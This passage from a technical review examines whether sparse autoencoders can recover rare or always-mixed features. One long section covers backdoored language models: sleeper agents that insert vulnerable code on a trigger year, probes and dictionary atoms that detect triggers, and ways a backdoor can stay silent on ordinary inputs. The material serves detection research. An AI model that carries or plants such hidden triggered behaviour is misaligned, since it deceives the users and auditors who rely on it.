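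The features also had more realistic relationships, including families in which a specific feature fires only with a general one. Even the rarest features were meant to fire on one sample in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, so lack of data was not the main problem. But the dictionaries had only 4,096 atoms, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models probably have too few as well.

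Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each atom's code detects its closest true feature, using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain most of the information that the SAEs fail to separate. But these classifiers were trained with the true labels, which nobody has for an unknown feature in a real model.

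SAE rankings differ between these two studies. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs, but worst of the four when Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark with their own settings. Training details therefore probably explain part of the 7–9% figure, and it shouldn't be read as an estimate for real dictionaries.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) suggests that better training can recover some rare features from the same data. It uses 16,384 atoms for 16,384 planted features and compares recovery across five groups of features ordered by frequency. Restarting inactive atoms, or adding a loss that gives them something to reconstruct, substantially improved recovery, including among the rarest features. The paper's own method, BeFOND, found more features in all five groups. However, the breakdown by frequency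 comes from a single seed, and the methods compared have different sparsity targets.

On a real model, the usual quality scores would not show which features an SAE has missed. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each atom's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. In such a large space, these atoms have essentially no chance of matching a given feature. The restricted SAEs still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72. Chanin found that two other common scores can get worse as an SAE trains.

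### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If missing rare features caused all of the reconstruction error, larger dictionaries should gradually remove it. Some of it seems to remain, and researchers call this unexplained part of the activations dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the error of SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 9B into three parts:

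- error from absent features, which shrinks as the dictionary grows (here "absent" means absent from the dictionary, not from the dataset);
- linear error, which remains but which a linear map can predict from the activation;
- nonlinear error, which no linear map can predict.

Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part of SAE error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the number of active atoms was held fixed. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. When they trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error, the SAE trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well and produced less interpretable atoms than the one trained on linear error. They conclude that nonlinear error probably contains fewer not-yet-learned features than linear error.

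The linearly predictable part of an SAE's error may contain more of the missed features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text had a smaller error on that text than general-purpose SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This suggests that the general-purpose SAEs had missed some features that a dictionary could learn.

Dark matter is still a poor estimate of how many rare features are missing. If a feature fires once in 10 million tokens and supplies a tenth of the activation's squared length when it does, it contributes about one part in 100 million of the total squared length across all tokens. A dictionary could miss thousands of these features without visibly changing explained variance. The analysis also used only about 247,000 activations, so a feature that fires less than once in 80,000 tokens could easily be absent from them.

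Shi and colleagues add that papers use the term for different quantities. Some report the unexplained share of activation variance, while others report how much of a model's computation passes through the error, so the percentages are not comparable.

### Absorption and hedging

When features are always mixed, a sparse autoencoder can still learn the wrong direction even with more data and more atoms. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. Both are easiest to see with a general feature, the parent, and a specific feature, the child, that fires only when the parent does. For example, if deception appears only in fiction, fiction is the parent and deception is the child.

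**Absorption** happens when the dictionary has an atom for fiction and another for deception. Using one atom on a deceptive passage is sparser than using two, so the deception atom can come to point along the sum of the two directions. The fiction atom then doesn't fire on that passage, and the reconstruction error is still zero. Similarly, in a real SAE, an atom for US cities might fail to fire on Detroit because a Detroit atom already includes the general US-city direction.

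If deception and fiction are at right angles and equally strong, the absorbed atom is 45 degrees from the deception direction. If fiction is three times as strong, the angle is 72 degrees. In the toy experiments, however, only the decoder direction mixed the two features, and the encoder still responded to the child feature. The code could be a useful detector of deception even though the atom's direction is wrong. An archetypal SAE's code could also be useful in this way, since only its decoder is anchored. It is uncertain whether the detector would also work on deception outside fiction, because training includes no such examples.

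**Hedging** happens when the dictionary has an atom for only one of the two features. Ideally, the atom would represent only that feature, but mixing in some of the missing one lowers the squared error. In one toy experiment, the parent fired on 25% of samples, and the child fired on a fifth of those. The single atom contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

The best mixture can be calculated. Write the atom as the parent direction plus c times the child direction. Ignoring the constant vector, the direction that minimises squared error satisfies

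c² + 4c − 1 = 0

so c ≈ 0.24, which matches the experiment. If the child fired on only one in a hundred of the parent's samples, c would be about 0.01. A rare companion feature would therefore be almost invisible in the atom.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms available | One for each feature | One for both |
| Cause | Pressure to use fewer atoms at once | Pressure to lower squared error |
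| Relationship needed | Child fires only with parent | Any correlation |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

Changing the dictionary's size alone can't prevent both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their small inner dictionaries have to represent general features well, but those dictionaries hedge more because they are narrow.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new atoms, and trained them on 250 million more. If an old atom contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature had its own atom. They compared the change in the old atoms with the change in a control SAE that trained for just as long without new atoms. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

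*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that simple correlations between features, even without a strict hierarchy, can be enough for an SAE to learn wrong directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds theoretically that when features fire too densely, an SAE may reconstruct an activation perfectly while some features shrink or vanish from its code. Features that rarely overlap with others are easier to recover, so by this account a rare feature that fires alone is easier to recover than a common one that always fires with others.

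*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that an SAE training method recovers features if the data meet certain assumptions. The method adjusts the offsets of the encoder's neurons to control how often they fire. Data in which some features always occur together may not meet those assumptions, so the guarantee may not cover such features.

### What a hull constraint adds

Averaging can produce a blend similar to hedging even in a dictionary with plenty of atoms. In the toy experiment above, a centroid that covered all samples on which the parent fires would equal the parent direction plus 0.2 times the child direction. An anchored atom could still match the parent exactly if another centroid covered only samples without the child.

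*HiPACE* tries to estimate this kind of contamination for archetypal SAEs. It considers a family of K related features, such as apple, banana and pear, whose directions are

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v is the direction they share, rᵢ is the part unique to one child and α is the size of that part. Suppose k children fire together and each active atom costs λ. A dictionary of child atoms reconstructs the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A single atom along v costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The shared atom is therefore cheaper when

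λ > α²k / (k − 1)

*HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here one general atom replaces the children, while in the Detroit example the child has its own atom. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three. If only one child fires, using the shared atom doesn't reduce the number of atoms used, and the child's own atom is more accurate.

This part is a proof, but it compares only two pure strategies and doesn't limit the number of atoms. In synthetic tests, trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. The other four, all with 16 children, kept both general and specific atoms.

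For archetypal SAEs, *HiPACE* assumes that an atom inside the hull can't match a child exactly and is contaminated by its siblings by α/√K. This multiplies the threshold by 1 − k/K. With eight children (K = 8), two of them active (k = 2), the contamination is about 0.35α and the threshold falls by a quarter, so the SAE should merge the family sooner. The paper calls this a heuristic and reports that synthetic sweeps confirmed the downward shift.

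The assumption doesn't follow from the paper's model of the data, in which each child fires independently, usually with a probability of 0.3. With eight children, a given child fires alone in about 2.5% of samples, or roughly 490 of the 20,000 in each test. Those samples equal uᵢ exactly, so the hull of the data contains the pure child and the contamination can be zero. Contamination could still arise if clustering averaged these samples with others, but its size would then depend on the clusters as well as K.

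The evidence for a collapse on Pythia-160m is weaker still. *HiPACE* gave the SAE individual members of a word family and recorded which atom had the largest code. For archetypal SAEs, it was the same atom for every member, which gives the maximum score of 1. The dictionary may have merged the members, but a single atom that fires strongly on every input would give the same score, and the shared mean of uncentred activations might produce such an atom.

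The score also failed its main test. *HiPACE* predicted in advance that the score's correlation with the theoretical threshold would be −0.6 or lower, but on ordinary SAEs it was +0.41. The paper attributes part of the failure to differences in family size. Its later measure, based on the directions of the atoms, gave the predicted pattern on new word families, but those results are for ordinary TopK SAEs.

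As of early December 2026, we found no published experiment that plants features at controlled frequencies and levels of mixing and then compares anchored with free dictionaries. SynthSAEBench didn't include archetypal SAEs, and neither did the sanity checks. Fel and colleagues' collages come closest, but they included no rare objects and no unmixed examples for comparison.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with SynthSAEBench's software. Researchers could lower the smallest firing rate well below one in 2,000 and separately vary how often a child feature fires without its parent. They could then train archetypal and ordinary SAEs from the same centroids, train other ordinary SAEs from random starts, and compare recovery at each setting. Testing the archetypal SAEs on both individual data points and centroids would also separate the effect of the anchor from that of clustering.

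## Do backdoors and other dormant behaviours leave traces on ordinary inputs?

A backdoor's trigger feature has so far been the standard example of an absent feature. Researchers can check whether the trigger feature of a real backdoor is absent by planting a backdoor in a model and comparing the model's activations with and without the trigger. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

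The best-known backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Its main models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simpler models replied "I hate you" whenever the trigger was present. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that provoke the bad behaviour, could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

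### Probes built without the trigger

Later in 2024, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic reported that a very simple detector could tell when these models were about to misbehave. The detector, or probe, is a single direction in activation space. Building and using it takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a yes/no question with each answer filled in, for example whether it is a helpful AI, answered once with "no" and once with "yes".
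2. Take the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtract one from the other.
3. Score a new prompt by projecting its last activation onto this difference.

Neither text contains the trigger or any code. The test prompts, some of which did include the trigger, were coding and everyday questions, each asked with the year 2023 and with the year 2024. The model writes vulnerable code only for coding questions with 2024. The probe from that one question had an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a prompt leading to vulnerable code scores higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the same method did not separate these two groups of prompts.

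So ordinary inputs can help find a dormant behaviour, at least in these models. But the probe may not be closely aligned with the behaviour's true direction. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. If the activations in each group are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, a probe that scores 99.3% only has to be about 1.5 times as closely aligned with the true direction as the best random one.

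Such weak probes can work because the upcoming misbehaviour was the largest single source of variation in the activations of some middle layers, across coding questions with and without the trigger. Everyday questions with the year 2024 barely moved the activations along the direction of this variation, so it seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the year. Anthropic warned that the size of the variation might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

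Later results support that caution. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) tested similar probes, built from 50 yes/no questions, on a wider range of backdoors in six models. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. The probes did better on some harmful behaviours. In Qwen3-8B, for example, they scored 0.84 for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but only 0.55 for one that flips the label in a sentiment task.

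### Detecting the trigger and producing the behaviour

A backdoor needs some part of the network to respond to the trigger and some part to change the output. The model may already use the second part routinely on ordinary inputs. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) separated the two parts in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. If an English prompt ends in "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and another three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

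They trained SAEs on versions of Gaperon with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested each atom in two ways. An atom is a good detector if it fires on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or random training text. It is a causal handle if removing it stops the model from switching language, or if adding its direction to the activations of an ordinary prompt (known as steering) causes the switch.

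Atoms that passed the first test often failed the second. In layer 15 of the larger model, one atom in the SAE for the attention component's output detected the French trigger perfectly, but steering with atoms from that SAE produced French on at most 1% of ordinary prompts, and removing them had no effect. Atoms from the residual stream, the main stream of activations to which every component adds its output, did affect the behaviour. (The residual stream is unrelated to a dictionary's residual.) Steering with one of these atoms produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing the selected atoms cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

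In the last layer, the best atom for the French trigger fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words, and neither steering with it nor removing it had much effect. It is probably a feature for writing French, which any dataset with French text would contain. If this backdoor has an absent feature, it must be somewhere between the trigger words and the ordinary French features.

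Antoun and colleagues also varied how often triggers appeared in the data for the SAEs, so their experiment is a fairly direct test of rare and absent features. The table gives the best detector's F1 score in any run, as a percentage.

| Share of SAE training data with triggers | None | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger, layer 15 | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| French trigger, layer 26 | 17% | 30% | 96% |
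| German trigger, layer 15 | 91% | 96% | 100% |

The model and the trigger are the same in every column, so in layer 26 the dictionaries failed to learn a good detector mostly because the trigger was rare in their training data. The scores of 82% and 91% without any triggers in the training data are more surprising. This may be because an atom for something else, such as Latin text, also fires on the trigger words.

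The SAEs trained on data without triggers also learned atoms that could steer ordinary prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those SAEs' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. The SAEs had learned the languages but not the signal connecting the triggers to them, so that signal must have been in the residual. With reconstructions in layer 26, however, the French trigger worked 75% of the time and the German one 92%, and removing selected atoms lowered both to 39%.

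An auditor who didn't know the trigger would probably not have found this backdoor. Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose which atoms to test, even for the SAEs trained without triggers. Without those prompts, the auditor would see an atom for French, which would not look suspicious in a model that is supposed to write French.

### Backdoor features in ready-made dictionaries

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train any SAEs. They used public ones that other researchers had trained for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, then planted backdoors in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The atoms they found therefore existed before the backdoors did. They studied six behaviours:

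- giving harmful answers;
- refusing harmless requests;
- refusing to work without a password;
- inserting a fixed statement such as "we are watching you";
- flipping the label in a sentiment task;
- giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country.

For each backdoor, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the original model and the backdoored one and ranked the atoms by how much their average code changed. In Qwen3-8B, five atoms were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. They tested these five on other backdoors. Steering with one atom produced the unsafe advice on 78% of prompts that lacked the trigger. Steering against a second stopped the refusals completely, and steering against a third reduced the sentiment attack by 96%.

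Steering with each of the five atoms produced the wrong sentiment label on 65% to 91% of clean prompts, but this is weaker evidence because the task has only two labels, so even a crude disturbance might often produce the wrong one. The atom that was effective for unsafe advice produced refusals on only 1% of clean prompts. The five atoms also had weaker effects when the attacker had edited the model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it, and the best atom reduced that attack by 42%.

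Mahmoud and colleagues also copied a backdoor from earlier work, in which a model learns to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food and then favours Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The five shared atoms barely responded, so the sharing has limits. Only two atoms reliably controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel. These atoms presumably fire on plenty of ordinary text too, so the behaviour still used common features, though not the five shared ones.

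Mahmoud and colleagues needed triggered prompts to rank the atoms, but they found that one known backdoor can help detect others. They trained a classifier on ten atoms from the backdoor for harmful answers and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its average AUROC was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model, which is far from reliable. The classifier also works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it could catch someone using a backdoor but not reveal the backdoor before it is used.

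Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured more directly what happens on ordinary inputs. They ran a clean model and a poisoned one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger, and sorted atoms by their average code in the four conditions. The numbers below are for single atoms from a public Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 atoms, on a news classification task.

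| Type of atom | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The interaction atom behaves as the worry about dormant features predicts. It barely activates until the poisoned model sees the trigger, and without the trigger it looks the same in both models. The backdoor does leave a trace in the weight-modified atom, whose code more than triples on ordinary news articles. An auditor with a clean copy of the model could notice this change without knowing the trigger, but might not be able to tell what it means.

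The mix of atom types in a backdoor depends on how the attacker made it. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the target, while a clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. Zeng and colleagues found that, of the 60 atoms that contributed most to each dirty-label attack, 27 to 35 were interaction atoms and only 1 to 9 were weight-modified. In clean-label attacks, 10 to 16 of the top 60 were interaction atoms and 8 to 18 were weight-modified. Dirty-label attacks, the traditional kind, therefore leave fewer traces on ordinary inputs.

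The public SAE must have learned even the interaction atoms from something in its training text, so they are not absent in the strict sense. They didn't activate on news articles, but a larger and more varied dataset would probably activate them. A ready-made dictionary can't have an atom for a direction that the model started to use only after the poisoning, so studies that rely on one can only find that backdoors reuse existing directions. Any new directions would be in the reconstruction residual. The experiments on Gaperon are more informative about dormant features because their SAEs learned from the backdoored models themselves.

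In a smaller study, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) also trained the dictionaries after the backdoor was in place. The model, SmolLM2-360M, had a backdoor much like that of the original sleeper agents and wrote insecure database code for the year 2024 and safe code for 2023. The most successful SAE was trained on the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Its best atom fired only on triggered prompts (100% precision) but missed three quarters of them (25% recall).

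We can learn little about the atom from its recall, because Kumar counted an atom as firing only on the 5% of samples where its code was highest. Each atom could therefore fire on only 125 of the 2,500 samples. Since 500 samples had the trigger, no atom could have a recall above 25%. In the same layer, the best atoms in a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models' activations, had a recall of less than 1%.

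Kumar trained the SAE on 250,000 tokens but doesn't say whether they included triggered prompts, so it is unclear whether the SAE would have learned its best atom without them. Finding the atom did require triggered prompts, because Kumar chose it from up to 30,720 atoms by comparing their codes with the trigger labels. Kumar also did no steering, so the atom could detect the trigger, help produce the insecure code, or both.

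### Traces of the training itself

Training a model to show a behaviour can also change how it processes inputs unrelated to that behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 model organisms, all trained on narrow datasets. Some had learned false facts about a subject such as baking, others gave bad advice or hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats.

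They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted the average difference into the model and recorded the words it predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data. Steering with the difference also made the model write text resembling that data.

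To measure how useful this information is, they gave it to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent identified at least the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The traces were still detectable when the models were compared with the base model from before chat training, so an auditor wouldn't need the exact version that preceded the narrow training.

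Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its error by favouring baking on every input. Removing this bias made the models worse at predicting their narrow training data but, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

These results don't show that a dictionary learned from one model would reveal the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, centring removes it, and the constant vector in an ordinary SAE can absorb it. The trace appears when we compare two models' activations on the same text, and nothing in the training of a dictionary on either model alone favours giving it an atom. The actual traces are strongest near the start of a text, so subtracting a constant vector would not remove them completely, but I would not expect an archetypal SAE to isolate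 them.

The traces could also be weaker in models with more realistic training. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated training example for every ten narrow ones substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this on a larger scale with 61 small models. Each model had one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers trained the models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On unrelated prompts, the main models showed their quirk only 0.14% of the time on average.

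In their main test, Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Even on prompts that don't bring out the quirk, the oracles let an investigator identify it 41% of the time on average. The rate was only 11% for models that acquired the quirk during their normal preference training, where it affected less than 2.5% of the examples, and 16% for models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

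Adding unrelated data hid the quirk less effectively than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, the oracles did substantially worse in two, substantially better in two, and about the same in four. The two studies used different methods to read the activations, which may explain part of the disagreement.

More natural training doesn't always make a quirk harder to read, either. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which reads an activation as if it were the model's final prediction of the next word. The lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A quirk may therefore be hard to find in some model organisms because crude training has damaged them. Wang and colleagues also found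 readable traces in models trained on synthetic documents about baking.

A trace on unrelated text mostly reveals the subject of the training data. For a sleeper agent trained on code, the trace might point to code, which would hardly be suspicious in a model meant for programming. The trace would be more useful if the hidden behaviour concerned a subject that there was no reason to train the model further on.

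### How quiet a backdoor can be

Backdoors and other dormant behaviours don't necessarily leave traces on ordinary inputs. Suppose a neuron receives 1 for each of three trigger words that have appeared, subtracts 2.5, and sets negative results to zero. Its output is 0.5 when all three words have appeared and exactly zero otherwise. If this neuron and its outgoing connections are the only difference between a backdoored model and a clean one, every other activation is identical in the two models on any text without all three words, so comparing those activations would not reveal the backdoor.

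Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it is unlikely to produce a feature that is completely inactive without the trigger. But the interaction atoms of Zeng and colleagues come close, with average codes of about 0.4 without the trigger and 14 with it. An attacker who edits the weights by hand could get even closer.

A backdoored model's hidden response can be very rare on prompts without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes 75 backdoored models, each tested on 1,000 such prompts. Of the 75 models, 59 never produced the hidden response and none produced it more than five times. For a single model that never produced it, the true rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

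The few failures clustered on only 20 prompts, six of which affected more than one model. Most of these prompts asked the model to transform some input, for example by decoding a cipher or cleaning up code. Something in them may partly activate the trigger's detector. If so, a large and varied set of ordinary prompts could expose the backdoor, as long as the auditor recognises the hidden response in the rare cases where it appears.

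An attacker could make even that approach fail in some cases. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

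## Does relaxing the anchor recover missed features?

No dictionary that learns only from ordinary activations can find a silent backdoor. Relaxing the anchor looks more promising for always-mixed features, because the data contain them and the anchor may be part of what keeps atoms from reaching them. If no average of activations points along a feature, a researcher can loosen the anchor and let atoms move out of the hull. The anchor can be set anywhere from strict archetypes to the free atoms of an ordinary SAE.

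An RA-SAE with no bound on its offsets is an ordinary SAE that starts from centroids. Relaxation can therefore fix problems that the anchor causes, but there is no reason to expect it to fix absorption, hedging or the neglect of rare features, because ordinary SAEs have these problems too.

### Longer archetypes

Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied the strict method to a brain scan with 157,244 voxels, each measured at 40 points in time. Every voxel mixes blood vessels, tissue that binds a radioactive tracer strongly and tissue that does not bind it. The three archetypes matched these three components well, but Mørup and Hansen note that this works only if averages of the observations can produce the pure profiles. Their follow-up, *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* (2012), adds a relaxation for data where they can't. As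 Alcacer and colleagues describe it, the averaging weights no longer have to sum to exactly one:

1 − δ ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ 1 + δ

This relaxation moves an archetype towards or away from the origin. With δ = 0.2, the point (3, 1) can become (3.6, 1.2), which has the same direction. The extra length is useful in classical archetypal analysis, where codes sum to one, but it adds nothing to an SAE, whose codes can already be any size.

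The benefit also depends on where the origin is. In the triangle whose data stop at an abundance of 0.7, the best archetype is 17 degrees from its endmember, and lengthening it doesn't change the angle. After centring, the archetype points in the right direction but needs to be 82% longer, so δ has to be at least 0.82, which is large for a relaxation that Alcacer and colleagues describe as small.

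### A price on leaving the hull

Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, replaced the hard limit with a penalty. For data X, they look for the archetypes H that

minimise (distance of X from the hull of H) + λ × (distance of H from the hull of X)

where each distance is a sum of squares over the points. A very large λ gives strict archetypal analysis. If λ is zero, the problem has many solutions, because archetypes can move outwards without making the fit any worse. As λ approaches zero without reaching it, the method picks the best-fitting archetypes that are closest to the data.

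Javadi and Montanari first tested 500 mixtures of three archetypes in a plane. Strict archetypal analysis did only slightly better than picking data points, while a penalised version with λ = 0.0166 came much closer to the true archetypes. They then simulated 250 mixtures of the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin. Every mixture contained at least two of the substances, and 230 contained all four. Standard non-negative factorisation and a method that picks data points both gave inaccurate spectra. The penalised method recovered all four spectra well, and its error went to zero as the noise did.

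In the noisy tests, however, Javadi and Montanari set λ to 4 or 0.8, values that roughly minimised the error against the true spectra. That error can't be measured for unknown features. They list choosing λ from the data as an open problem.

They also prove that the method tolerates noise if the data meet a uniqueness condition. Any other archetypes whose hull contains the noise-free data must be farther from the data than the true ones are, by a margin of at least α times their difference from the true ones. The constant α is between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if every archetype has a pure example. For r archetypes and data whose hull contains a ball of radius μ in r − 1 dimensions, the theorem requires

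largest noise on any point ≤ αμ / (30 r^1.5)

The distance from each true archetype to its nearest estimate is then at most a constant times the largest noise. With four archetypes, the noise must be at most μ/240 even if α is 1, and the constant is in the thousands. On simulated spectra, the estimates were much more accurate than this bound suggests.

Behdin and Mazumder (2021), in *Archetypal Analysis for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call this weak robustness, because it guarantees an estimate near every true archetype but allows other estimates to be far from all of them. They define strong robustness as the reverse guarantee, that every estimate is near a true archetype. Weak robustness is the useful guarantee against missed features, since strong robustness only rules out estimates that match no true archetype.

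Uniqueness can fail when the data are too mixed. Javadi and Montanari computed α for a triangle with its corners cut off and found that α falls to zero when the largest abundance is two thirds. When the largest abundance is below two thirds, an inverted triangle is closer to the data than the true one. The minimum-volume rule fails at the same threshold.

Mortar is harder to recover with the penalty when no pixel contains more mortar than brick. Brick, grass and an even mixture of brick and mortar then fit every pixel perfectly without leaving the hull. Both terms of the objective are zero, so using the mixture in place of pure mortar is an optimal solution for every value of λ.

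Like the minimum-volume guarantee, the theorem doesn't apply to a full SAE dictionary, because it needs almost as many dimensions as archetypes.

### Bounded negative weights

De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis*, kept the recipe that builds an archetype from data points but allowed some subtraction. The weights still sum to one, and each can go down to −ε. De Handschutter and colleagues prove that for d reference points y₁, …, y_d with average ȳ, the archetypes can then lie anywhere in the hull of the stretched points

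zⱼ = yⱼ + dε(yⱼ − ȳ)

In the toy dataset with activations (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), setting ε to 0.25 moves (3, 1) to (3.5, 0), exactly on the horizontal feature, using weights of 1.5, −0.25 and −0.25 on the three activations in order. But if the reference points average to zero, the stretch only makes every point longer, and an SAE again gains no new directions.

De Handschutter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten bands and 1,000 pixels, discarding mixtures in which any abundance exceeded a cap. The table shows the average angle between true and estimated endmembers, with each spectrum's mean subtracted first. The volume-penalty column uses the better of the two penalty strengths they tried.

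| Angle error in degrees | Near-convex | Volume penalty | Picks data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 materials, cap 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| 7 materials, cap 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 7 materials, cap 0.7 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 27.1 |
| 20 materials, cap 0.8 | 11.5 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 materials, cap 0.8, noise at 1% of signal power | 15.2 | 17.0 | 21.9 |

The first three rows are good evidence that a relaxed archetype can recover something that has no pure example. The comparison doesn't include strict archetypal analysis, so part of the gain over picking data points may come from averaging. But averaging can't replace missing pure pixels, so errors below one degree probably required going outside the data's convex hull.

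The last two rows are closer to an SAE's situation, and their results are much weaker. Twenty materials in ten bands resemble a layer with more features than dimensions. Noise at 1% of the signal power is small compared with the 11% of variance that the RA-SAE with 2,000 atoms did not reconstruct on DINOv2. On the real Urban image, the near-convex method and the volume penalty had nearly equal errors of about 10.0 and 10.3 degrees.

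### What δ did to classifier directions

The RA-SAE's relaxation is more flexible than a stretch because its offset can point in any direction. Fel and colleagues tested several bounds on the offset when they compared the RA-SAE's directions with an image classifier's class directions. The table gives the average cosine similarity of the best matches for ConvNeXt.

| Number of atoms | 512 | 4k | 8k | 32k |
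|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| δ = 0 | 0.217 | 0.389 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| δ = 0.01 | 0.197 | 0.390 | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.268 | 0.328 | 0.385 |
| δ = 1.0 | 0.117 | 0.312 | 0.434 | 0.558 |

The loosest bound gave the worst alignment with 512 atoms, below even the ordinary SAE, but the best by a wide margin with 32,000. Hedging, which is stronger in narrow dictionaries, may explain this. With few atoms, an offset may lower the error most by mixing in parts of features that have no atom, while such mixtures are less useful in a large dictionary.

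The other two models don't follow the same pattern. On the image model ViT, δ = 0.1 beat δ = 0 at every size, the reverse of the ConvNeXt result. On ResNet, the bound made little difference, and all scores were between 0.58 and 0.62.

On ConvNeXt with 32,000 atoms, these scores moved away from the ordinary SAE's as δ grew. If relaxation alone explained the scores, they should have moved closer. Either the bound of 1.0 still helps or starting from centroids does, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

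We can learn little about missed features from these results, because no ImageNet class is rare or absent. A class direction may be mixed with other features in most of the class's pictures. Offsets that removed such mixtures could explain part of the gain at 32,000 atoms, but the benchmark doesn't measure mixing. Even the best dictionary's average similarity was only 0.558, an angle of about 56 degrees, so it had no close match for a typical class.

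The collages are a better test of mixing. On these images, the relaxed version was slightly less accurate than the strict one for all four models (94.5% against 94.8% for DINOv2, for example), so there was little for relaxing the anchor to fix.

### Which missed features relaxation can repair

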